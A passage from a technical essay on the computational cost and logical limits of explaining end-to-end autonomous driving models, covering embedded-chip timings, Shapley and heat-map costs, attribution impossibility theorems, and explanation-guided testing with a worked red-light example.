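where $F_o$ is the number of operations in part $o$ of the model, $B_o$ is the number of bytes it moves, $R$ is the number of operations the chip performs per second, and $W$ is its memory speed. For the rover's model, the estimate is 108 ms on an RTX 5090 graphics card and 340 ms on Thor. Thor is slightly faster at arithmetic in this calculation, but its memory is less than a sixth as fast.

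Recent papers have measured how much time driving models already take on embedded computers. *Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU* (2026) tested a vision transformer for vehicles. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) tested two larger driving models, SimWAM and DriveWAM, on a computer mounted in a car. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accelerated Alpamayo 1.5 on a Jetson Thor, a robotics computer with the same memory speed as the vehicle version but 128 GB of memory, according to NVIDIA.

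| Model | Computer | Time per run | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Jetson AGX Orin | 21 ms | 19 ms |
| SimWAM | Jetson AGX Orin, in a car | 1,710 ms | 870 ms |
| DriveWAM | Jetson AGX Orin, in a car | 5,105 ms | 3,733 ms |
| Alpamayo 1.5, one path | Jetson Thor | 3,770 ms | 944 ms |
| Alpamayo 1.5, six paths | Jetson Thor | 14,597 ms | 1,523 ms |

The times for the vision transformer are calculated from its frame rate. The four larger entries are all several times 100 ms, even after optimisation, so these models leave no time within the budget for a separate explanation. Jeon and colleagues point out that developers often pair such a slow model with a small, fast one that handles immediate safety. A written reason from the slow model may then not explain an emergency manoeuvre that came from the fast one.

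Memory is also limited. Alpamayo 1 needs 21.5 GB, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). An ensemble of five such models, like the ensembles that compete with ThirdEye, would need more than 100 GB. Alpamayo 1.5 needs 31.6 GB to generate six paths, which is almost all of Orin's memory. FlashDrive reduces this to 18.3 GB by storing most weights at lower precision.

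Extra computation also uses power, and the car has to remove the heat. Lin and colleagues estimate that every 100 W of computing requires another 77 W of cooling. In their model of an electric car with eight cameras, running everything on graphics cards reduced the driving range by up to 12 percent. A separate chip for explanations would save time on the main computer but add to the power and cooling load.

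### A simple cost model

The time for an explanation is approximately

$$T = \frac{N t}{k},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the method runs the network, $t$ is the time per run, and $k$ is the speed-up from processing several inputs together. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), on mobile phone networks, gives similar formulas. It puts the cost of an attention map at about one extra layer of the network, while a Shapley estimate with $m$ samples costs $m$ full runs.

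The value of $k$ depends on how much of the chip a single run leaves idle. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports times for three robot models on Jetson Orin and Jetson Thor. One model took 310 ms on Orin for a single input and 677 ms for 20 inputs together. Processing the 20 separately would have taken 6.2 s, so $k$ was about 9. Across all three models and both computers, $k$ was between 9 and 14.

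A method that changes the camera images, such as masking, may gain much less because the model has to process every altered image again. When Jeon and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1 six copies of its input, image processing took 5.63 times as long as for one copy, so $k$ was only 1.07. Generating the text took 1.32 times as long, which gives a $k$ of 4.5. The speed-up for masking methods may be close to 1.07.

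Take a network with a forward pass of 20 ms, about the same as the vision transformer on Orin. The calculation below assumes that

- a backward pass, which calculates gradients, also takes 20 ms, because the method needs gradients only for the image and not for the weights;
- nothing else uses the chip;
- creating the altered images and combining the results takes no time;
- the Shapley calculation runs the network once for each subset of features and stores the result.

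| Explanation | Runs of the network | Time if $k=1$ | Time if $k=10$ | Distance at 20 m/s if $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient map | 1 forward, 1 backward | 40 ms | 40 ms | 0.8 m |
| Gradient map from 50 noisy samples | 50 forward, 50 backward | 2 s | 0.2 s | 40 m |
| Heat map from 4,000 random masks | 4,000 forward | 80 s | 8 s | 1.6 km |
| Exact Shapley values, 10 features | 1,024 forward | 20.5 s | 2.0 s | 410 m |
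| Exact Shapley values, 20 features | 1,048,576 forward | 5.8 hours | 35 minutes | 419 km |

Only the single gradient map fits within 100 ms. It adds just 20 ms, since the car has to run the forward pass anyway. After that forward pass, the remaining 80 ms is enough for four more in sequence. Fitting 4,000 masks into the same time would require a $k$ of 1,000. For a model as large as Alpamayo 1.5, processing the masks one after another would take about 63 minutes on Jetson Thor at the optimised speed.

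Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical as features are added, because $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. If the output for each subset is stored, ten features require 1,024 runs. The algorithm printed in *ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) recalculates the outputs for every feature, which takes $n \times 2^n$ runs, or 10,240 for ten features.

Sampling avoids the exponential growth. With 20 features, each random order requires 19 new runs, because the results with no features and with all of them are the same in every order. A hundred orders therefore need about 1,900 runs, or 38 s on this network. The result is an estimate, and halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

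### Timings from the case studies

The table collects times for explanations and checks from the earlier cases. None of them comes from a car's own computer.

| Explanation or check | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp heat map | 2.0 ms | Laptop graphics chip |
| ThirdEye score for one image | About 0.3 to 1.9 s | Desktop processor |
| Written reason in Alpamayo-R1 | 70 ms | Workstation graphics card |
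| Check of a reason against a path, fastest lane-aware judge | 102 ms | Remote server |
| Heat map for an end-to-end planner, from a search over image regions | 3 to 21 minutes | Research computer |
| VeriX explanation of a traffic sign | 854 s | Research computer |
| Proof that a small tree never misses in simplified Pong | Under 5 s, once | Research computer |

The range for ThirdEye is an estimate because the retest reported only that it was 105 times slower than ensembles. The lower figure assumes an ensemble of five networks and the upper figure one of 50. The proof about the tree differs from the other entries because an engineer can finish it before the car drives.

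These times will usually be longer in a vehicle, but how much longer is hard to predict. *Beyond aggregate scores* found that desktop speed predicts embedded speed imperfectly, and recommends timing the compiled software on the intended computer. Alpamayo 1.5 took 717 ms per run on an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card and 3,770 ms on Jetson Thor, about five times as long. With FlashDrive, the ratio rose to six. If the 70 ms reason slowed by the same ratio, it would take about 0.4 s.

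### Reusing attention

The cheapest heat map uses numbers that the network has already calculated. Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, did this for SpatialDETR, a transformer that finds road users in images from six cameras. For each detected object, they combined the attention weights $A_{l,h}$ from every layer $l$ and every attention head $h$ (one of several attention calculations within a layer):

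$$S = \max_l \max_h A_{l,h}.$$

Covering the parts of the images ranked highest by maps that combined several layers made detection worse about as quickly as with a version of Grad-CAM, which needs gradients and considerably more memory and time. Maps from only the last layer did worse, because different layers respond to different parts of an object. The combined maps also passed a randomisation test.

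The paper gives no timings, but another measurement suggests that such maps can add little time. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026), variations on a simple heat map added at most 0.2 ms for a batch of 16 images when they shared the basic map's forward pass. That test did not run on the intended small chip.

The developer gives up coverage and some faithfulness. Beemelmanns and colleagues' maps are coarse and exist only for objects that the network has detected. If the network misses a pedestrian, it produces no map for them, although this is the failure an engineer most needs to understand. The maps also explain why the network detected an object, not why the car planned a particular path. The tests on PlanT 2.0 showed that a planner's attention can be a poor guide to which road users change its plan.

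### Training a network to predict explanations

A developer can also pay most of the cost before the car drives. The method FastSHAP trains a second network to output all the Shapley values $\phi_i$ in one forward pass. During training, it draws random subsets $S$ of the features and penalises the second network by

$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2,$$

where $v(S)$ is the driving model's output with only the features in $S$, and $v(\varnothing)$ is its output with none. FastSHAP chooses how often to draw each subset so that the true Shapley values give the lowest average penalty. Training therefore does not require anyone to calculate exact Shapley values first. If the second network were as large as the one in the example, it would add 20 ms instead of 5.8 hours.

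Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, applied a similar idea to a driving planner. They wrote a cost $J_i$ for each of six rules, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit. The "pressure" from a rule is the average size of the cost's gradient with respect to the planned path $X$:

$$g_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert \nabla_X J_i \rVert^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of values that describe the path. A large value means that a small change to the path would change the cost considerably. Calculating the pressures exactly for all six rules takes repeated backward passes. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a small added network to predict them from features that the planner has already computed, in the same forward pass.

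Each pressure is tied to a specific rule, which makes it more useful for safety work than a highlighted area of an image. But the gradient goes back only as far as the path, not through the planner, so a path that comes too close to the car ahead has a high collision pressure even if that car had no effect on the planner's output. The pressure describes how the finished path relates to the rule, not why the planner chose that path. A direct check of the rule could reveal the same violation without a learned prediction.

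Predicting explanations also adds a source of error. The second network learns from ordinary driving, so it may be wrong in unusual scenes, where a correct explanation matters most.

### Explaining only some frames

Explaining only one frame in ten cuts the average load by 90 percent, but each explanation still takes just as long. If a method needs 80 s, the car has travelled 1.6 km by the time the result is ready. Explaining fewer frames can also miss short events that occur between them. In the Tempe log, the prediction that Herzberg was a stationary cyclist lasted only a tenth of a second.

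A trigger could select the important frames instead. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests "reasoning on demand" as future work, in which the model would write a reason only in dangerous or ambiguous scenes. On NVIDIA's workstation, this would save 70 of the 99 ms in each frame without a written reason. However, it is difficult to recognise dangerous or ambiguous scenes without the reasoning. If the trigger relies on the model's uncertainty, it will skip the frames in which the model is confident but wrong.

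### Faster algorithms and dedicated hardware

Some methods can do the same work in fewer steps. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) reports that spacing the steps between the blank and the real image unevenly speeds up Integrated Gradients by up to 3.6 times.

Specialised chips can provide larger gains. *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) ran several explanation methods on tensor processing units, chips designed for the matrix calculations in neural networks. The methods were 39 times faster on average than earlier accelerated versions and 69 times more energy-efficient. Siddique and colleagues then replaced exact multiplication with an approximate version, which doubled energy efficiency at similar accuracy. Their tests used image and network-traffic data, not driving data.

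Even a 39-fold speed-up does not change how the computation time for exact Shapley values grows with the number of features. It would reduce the 20-feature example from 5.8 hours to about nine minutes, but five more features would cancel most of that gain. Dedicated hardware is more useful for methods that are already close to the time limit. With the same speed-up, a map that takes 2 s to compute from 50 noisy samples would take about 50 ms. The developer would have to add a chip, provide power and cooling for it, and possibly accept approximation errors that nobody has tested on the driving model.

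### Recording now and explaining later

If nobody needs the explanation during the drive, the car can store its inputs for a data centre to compute the explanation later. This reduces the computing done in the car but requires more storage. Eight two-megapixel cameras, each recording ten images a second at three bytes per pixel, would produce 480 MB a second without compression. That would fill the 256 GB of built-in storage on the Thor developer kit in about nine minutes. A car could keep only the last 30 seconds (14.4 GB) and save them permanently after a collision or an alarm. However, a violation that triggered no alarm, such as illegally passing a school bus, would leave no record unless someone reported it immediately.

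The recording must also contain enough data to reproduce the original decision. Alpamayo's paths start from random values, so the car has to store those values as well as the images. Compressing the images saves space but may change the output slightly.

The data centre also has to run the same version of the model as the car, because FlashDrive changes how the model drives as well as how fast it runs. In 100 simulated scenes, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, while the rate of driving in the wrong lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51. An explanation from the original Alpamayo 1.5 could therefore be wrong about a car that used the accelerated version.

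### Deadlines for alarms, passengers and engineers

How much delay is acceptable depends on who or what has to act on the explanation.

| Use | Approximate deadline | Methods that could meet it in the 20 ms example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a plan before the car follows it | Under 100 ms | Attention map, single gradient map |
| Alarm for an obstacle 3 s ahead | 0.5 s | Noisy gradient maps, if $k$ is at least 4 |
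| Telling a passenger about a gradual error | 1 to 2 s | Noisy gradient maps |
| Engineer's report | Hours or days | Random masks, Shapley values, proofs for small networks |

The half-second limit for the alarm comes from the braking distance. At 20 m/s, a stationary obstacle 3 s ahead is 60 m away. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 m, which leaves 10 m, or 0.5 s, to calculate the explanation and start braking. A monitor that needs 1 s to calculate its score would therefore warn too late unless the car brakes harder.

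A message to a passenger must also leave the passenger time to react. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that handing control to a person usually takes a few seconds. If a passenger took 2.2 s to reach full braking and the car had barely slowed by then, it would be about 16 m from the same obstacle. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would need 25 m to stop, so even an instant message would come too late.

Messages are more useful when the danger builds gradually. If the car that misread the 35 mph sign accelerates at 2 m/s², it gains about 9 mph in two seconds, so a passenger who then sees "speed limit 85" still has time to intervene, at least on an empty road. A message that only has to inform the passenger, for example about why the car stopped, can arrive after the manoeuvre.

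An engineer can wait hours for one explanation but may need many of them. An hour of driving at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames. At 80 s each, heat maps from random masks would take one computer 33 days. A thousand computers would finish in 48 minutes, because each frame can be explained independently. A data centre can therefore average explanations over a whole drive, even with a method too slow to explain a single frame in time for the car to brake.

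## What local and global explanations each establish about a constraint

The methods in the earlier sections differ in accuracy, in the computation they need, and in the kind of statement they can support. A safety constraint has the form $\forall s \in O:\; C(s)$, where $O$ is the set of situations in the operational design domain and $C(s)$ means that the required condition holds in situation $s$. A single violation refutes the constraint, but confirming it requires an argument that covers every situation in $O$.

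### One situation, a neighbourhood or many situations

A local explanation concerns one situation $s_0$. If the car violated the constraint there, the violation alone shows that the car does not always satisfy it, and the explanation may identify the cause. If the car behaved correctly, the explanation can still show that it did so for the wrong reason, for example that it stopped at a red light only because the vehicle ahead stopped. This is not a violation, but it gives an engineer grounds to expect one when no vehicle is ahead.

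A proof such as VeriX's extends the claim from $s_0$ to a neighbourhood $N$ of similar inputs. It establishes only that the output stays the same, so an engineer needs two further premises to reach the constraint:

$$C(s_0) \;\wedge\; \text{same output throughout } N \;\wedge\; \text{same output required throughout } N \;\Rightarrow\; \forall s \in N:\; C(s).$$

Neighbourhoods are also tiny compared with the domain. Suppose each proof lets every pixel vary by 5 percent of the brightness range in either direction, and so covers a tenth of each pixel's range. Covering all possible images of 1,024 grey pixels would take at least $10^{1024}$ proofs. Nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, but engineers have no exact description of the ones a camera could record.

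Global explanations cover many situations, but a constraint must hold in every situation it applies to. An average can hide a few serious failures, and a sample leaves out situations that nobody recorded. A surrogate can cover every situation, but it is a different model, so a proof about it may not hold for the original.

| Kind of explanation | Strongest claim it supports | What it leaves open | Case |
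|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map with an intervention test | These regions drove the output in the tested images | Whether the output was right, and all other images | PilotNet |
| Alarm based on heat maps | This second looks unusual compared with normal driving | Whether the car is breaking a constraint | ThirdEye |
| Written reason | The reason matches the path, and editing it can move the path | Whether the stated factor caused the decision | Alpamayo |
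| Proof about one input | The output stays the same for every input within a bound | Whether the output is right, and every input outside the bound | VeriX |
| Average of local explanations | The model uses, or hardly uses, some information in recorded scenes | Rare failures, and whether the model uses the information correctly | Trajectory predictors |
| Proof about an extracted tree | The tree obeys the constraint in a modelled world | States where the network acts differently, and errors in the model | VIPER |
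| Search of recorded driving | No recorded frame breaks the rule | Everything outside the recordings | ASQ-IT |
| Trace to training events | These events determined this choice | Whether the agent chooses correctly elsewhere | D'BEAST |
| Crash log combined with design rules | The same fault affects every situation where the rule applies | Other causes of the same violation | Tempe |

Of the rows based on a single event, the Tempe row contains the most general claim, but only because investigators also had the software's written rules.

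### The attribution theorem

An engineer who checks following distance wants to know how the car would respond if the gap were slightly smaller. It is tempting to read the answer from an attribution: if the gap contributed strongly to the braking, a smaller gap should mean harder braking. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for common methods this inference may be no better than guessing. Their theorem applies under four conditions:

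- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each attribution depends only on that feature's function and baseline values.
- The baseline contains values of the feature outside the range of changes that the engineer is asking about.
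- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line behaviour outside it.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the most popular way to calculate Shapley values for a model's output, are both complete and linear. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Suppose the engineer uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "braking increases as the gap shrinks" and "braking decreases as the gap shrinks". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

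$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No way of reading the attribution can guarantee more.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently but receive the same attribution. A controller with one input, the gap $g$, is enough to illustrate the idea. Controllers A and B both brake at 3 m/s² when the gap is 20 m. The baseline consists of gaps of 40 and 60 m, where both brake at 1 m/s². With only one feature, completeness fixes its attribution at $3 - 1 = 2$ for both controllers. Between 15 and 25 m, however, they follow

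$$\text{A: } 3 + 0.2\,(20 - g), \qquad \text{B: } 3 - 0.2\,(20 - g).$$

At 18 m, controller A brakes at 3.4 m/s² and controller B at 2.6 m/s². Controller B brakes less as it gets closer, which the attribution of 2 does not show.

### Replies to the theorem

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. None of the data came from driving, and each image feature was a single pixel. Attributions for whole objects, such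 as a pedestrian, might predict the response better, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

Some methods fall outside the theorem's conditions. A gradient correctly describes the response to a sufficiently small change. Deleting a road user and recomputing the plan measures the response to that deletion directly. The theorem is therefore not an objection to the deletion tests on PlanT 2.0, or to comparing a predictor's errors with and without neighbours.

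Another possible remedy is to calculate Shapley values only from realistic combinations of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends a related impossibility result to this version when features are correlated. In its experiments, the ranking of two correlated features with equal effects flipped about half the time under both SHAP settings tested. Those experiments used a software package's approximation, so they are not a definitive test of the remedy.

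The most useful reply is to restrict the class of models. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour that the output alone left possible, given what the user already knows about the model. A gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because the slope can be completely different a tiny distance away. It becomes informative if the user also knows limits on the slope and on how fast it changes. Likewise, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a known maximum depth. But an engineer can read a shallow tree directly, so this reply helps least with the large networks that most need explaining.

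Günther and colleagues also prove that a rule is informative about trees of unlimited depth if it holds for every input in a region, but not if it holds for only 99 percent of them. With exceptions allowed, the tree could do anything at the points an engineer checks. Proofs therefore have a logical advantage over heuristics such as Anchors. VeriX has this advantage fully only when its explanation is empty, meaning that no pixel has to stay fixed.

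If one gradient or SHAP explanation is uninformative for a class of models, so is any finite number of them, including the values that researchers average into a global explanation. This result concerns certainty, so many explanations might still show that a dangerous behaviour is improbable. Günther and colleagues leave that question to future work. Their proofs cover tabular data, and they accept that explanations can be a useful heuristic for finding bugs.

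A feature's average SHAP value can also be zero when the model's output depends on that feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with data points arranged in a ring, where one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point although the output varies with it. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of features that lie off the ring, and the outputs there can cancel the effect. If each column of the data table is shuffled separately before the values are calculated, a small average does justify discarding the feature, but the feature could still have a large effect in a few rare scenes.

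### Whether local explanations are insufficient for driving

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja and colleagues write that "local explanations are insufficient" in autonomous driving, where avoiding collisions depends on understanding the model. Local explanations may be inaccurate or apply to only part of the state space, which is one reason they train decision trees to drive the car directly.

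One example constraint is that the car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² when a person is within 5 m. To verify it, a program lists the box of states that leads to each leaf and finds the highest acceleration in the part of the box where the constraint applies. Suppose one leaf sets the acceleration to $1 + 0.5d - 0.1v$, for distances $d$ up to 5 m and speeds $v$ from 0 to 20 m/s. A linear formula always reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, here at $d = 5$ and $v = 0$, where the acceleration is 3.5 m/s². The leaf passes even though the car may accelerate towards a person at 3.5 m/s², so the proof ensures safety only if the constraint is strict enough.

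The conclusion of Paleja and colleagues about confirming constraints follows from their logical form, but it would be wrong to conclude that local explanations have no place in safety work. The Tempe log described only a few seconds of one drive, yet it led investigators to a fault that affected every object whose label changed.

Local explanations can also direct tests. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, used heat maps to find roads on which a lane-keeping network would fail. They began with 55 simulated roads that DAVE-2 could drive without leaving the lane. Twelve control points defined the shape of each road. XMutant repeats the following steps:

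1. Drive the road and compute a heat map for every camera frame.
2. Calculate how much the heat map changes from one frame to the next, and average this over each section of road.
3. Pick a control point at random, with a higher chance for sections where the heat maps changed more.
4. Move the point sideways by half the road's width and drive the new road.

The comparison method, DeepJanus, picks control points with equal probability. The table shows the share of roads the car had driven off after a given number of changes. The XMutant figures are for Grad-CAM++ maps with a random direction of movement.

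| Changes to each road | DeepJanus | XMutant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 49% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% |
| 20 | 75% | 95% |
| 30 | 84% | 95% |

Using heat maps to choose where XMutant changed the road helped, but also using them to choose the direction of the change brought no clear improvement. The gain in speed was statistically significant in five of the nine setups that Chen and colleagues tried. They did not compare XMutant with a simpler guide, such as choosing the section where the car strayed furthest from the centre of the lane, so part of the benefit may not require heat maps.

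This use of local explanations avoids much of the problem that the attribution theorem raises. A misleading heat map may waste a test, but it cannot make a failure count as a success, because the simulator records whether the car left the road.

### Testing the behaviour directly

If the simulator decides what counts as a failure, an engineer might skip explanations altogether and test or verify the behaviour itself. This objection applies to local and global explanations alike, and Bilodeau and colleagues partly support it. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, they suggest changing the feature at random $n$ times and running the model each time. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, the probability of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ is at least

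$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the effect of one feature with a probability of 92 percent and never produce a false positive. For ten features that vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability of over 90 percent requires roughly 20,000 runs, which take less than seven minutes at 20 ms each. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method cannot cover a whole camera image. The engineer also needs a reliable value for $L$.

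The bound is simpler for tests of whether the car obeys a constraint. If $n$ independent trials produce no violations, the violation rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence, by the same calculation as for the school buses. A car that gives way correctly in 3,000 simulated pedestrian crossings could still fail in up to one crossing in 1,000, or up to ten times a day in a fleet that meets 10,000 crossings a day.

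Testing for rare outcomes takes far more trials. To demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this calculation, which Kalra and Paddock made in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

Formal verification can cover every state in a model of the world, and it needs no explanation either. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car at position $x$ that approaches a stop sign at position $m$. The car may accelerate only if

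$$2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(A\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon v),$$

where $v$ is its speed, $A$ its highest acceleration, $b$ its braking and $\varepsilon$ now the time until its next decision. At 10 m/s, with $A = 2$ m/s², $b = 4$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ s, the sign must be at least 14.0 m away. Any car that follows this rule, and otherwise brakes, will stop in time.

But a camera network receives pixels instead of $m$, and an engineer cannot state the rule in pixels without first defining what a stop sign looks like in every image. Fulton and colleagues tried to solve this problem in a video game by matching parts of the screen to stored pictures of dangerous objects and then blocking unsafe actions. They acknowledge that this does not ensure the matching is reliable.

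### What explanations add to testing

The $3/n$ bound assumes that the trials resemble real driving, and it limits only the average failure rate. If a car always fails in a condition that accounts for one crossing in 1,000, there is a 5 percent chance that 3,000 random crossings will not include that condition. An engineer who suspects the condition needs only one test to see the failure. If the car instead fails in one of every ten crossings under that condition, 29 targeted tests give a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, while random testing would need about 30,000.

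An explanation can give engineers reason to suspect that a car violates a constraint. It can also cast doubt on a test the car passed, for example by showing that the car stops at red lights only when other vehicles stop. Such a car will pass every red-light test in which a vehicle ahead stops. After a failure, an explanation may reveal other situations in which the car would fail for the same reason.

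Engineers can get ideas about where to look for failures from crash statistics, experience or an automated search, as well as from explanations. An explanation is worth using if it leads them to failures sooner than these alternatives would. XMutant provides some evidence that explanations can do this, but it compares them only with random changes to simulated roads.

### From one red light to a general test

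A car must not cross the stop line while the light is red. An end-to-end model might have obeyed this constraint in every recorded drive.

In one evening recording, the car stops at a red light behind a braking van. An engineer edits the light to green, and the planned path barely changes. When the engineer restores the red light and removes the van, the planned path crosses the stop line. In this scene, the car stopped because of the van rather than the red light. An artefact in the edited image might have affected the model's output, so the engineer treats the result as a finding that needs further testing.

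To test whether the model ignores red lights whenever no vehicle ahead is stopping, the engineer removes the vehicle ahead from 200 other recordings of red lights. The plan crosses the line in 12 of them, and in all 12 the sun is low behind the traffic light. This suggests the narrower hypothesis that the model misses red lights in low sun and relies on the vehicle ahead when there is one.

A simulator can separate the two hypotheses by varying the sun and the vehicle independently. Suppose that 50 approaches in each condition produce these violations:

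| Sun | Vehicle ahead | No vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Low | 0 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

The constraint does not hold, at least in the simulator, and the broad hypothesis looks wrong too. The three conditions without violations have not yet been shown to be safe, since no violations in 50 trials is still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 6 percent. If one in 500 approaches is in low sun with no vehicle ahead, this fault would make the car run a red light on about six of every 10,000 approaches. Random testing would need about 5,000 approaches for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

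The developer retrains the model with more images of traffic lights in low sun. The engineer repeats the original edit, which removes the van, and the car now stops at the line. In 3,000 new simulated approaches in low sun with no vehicle ahead, it never crosses on red, so the violation rate in that condition is at most about 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Retraining may have changed how the model behaves in the other three conditions, so the engineer has to test those again.
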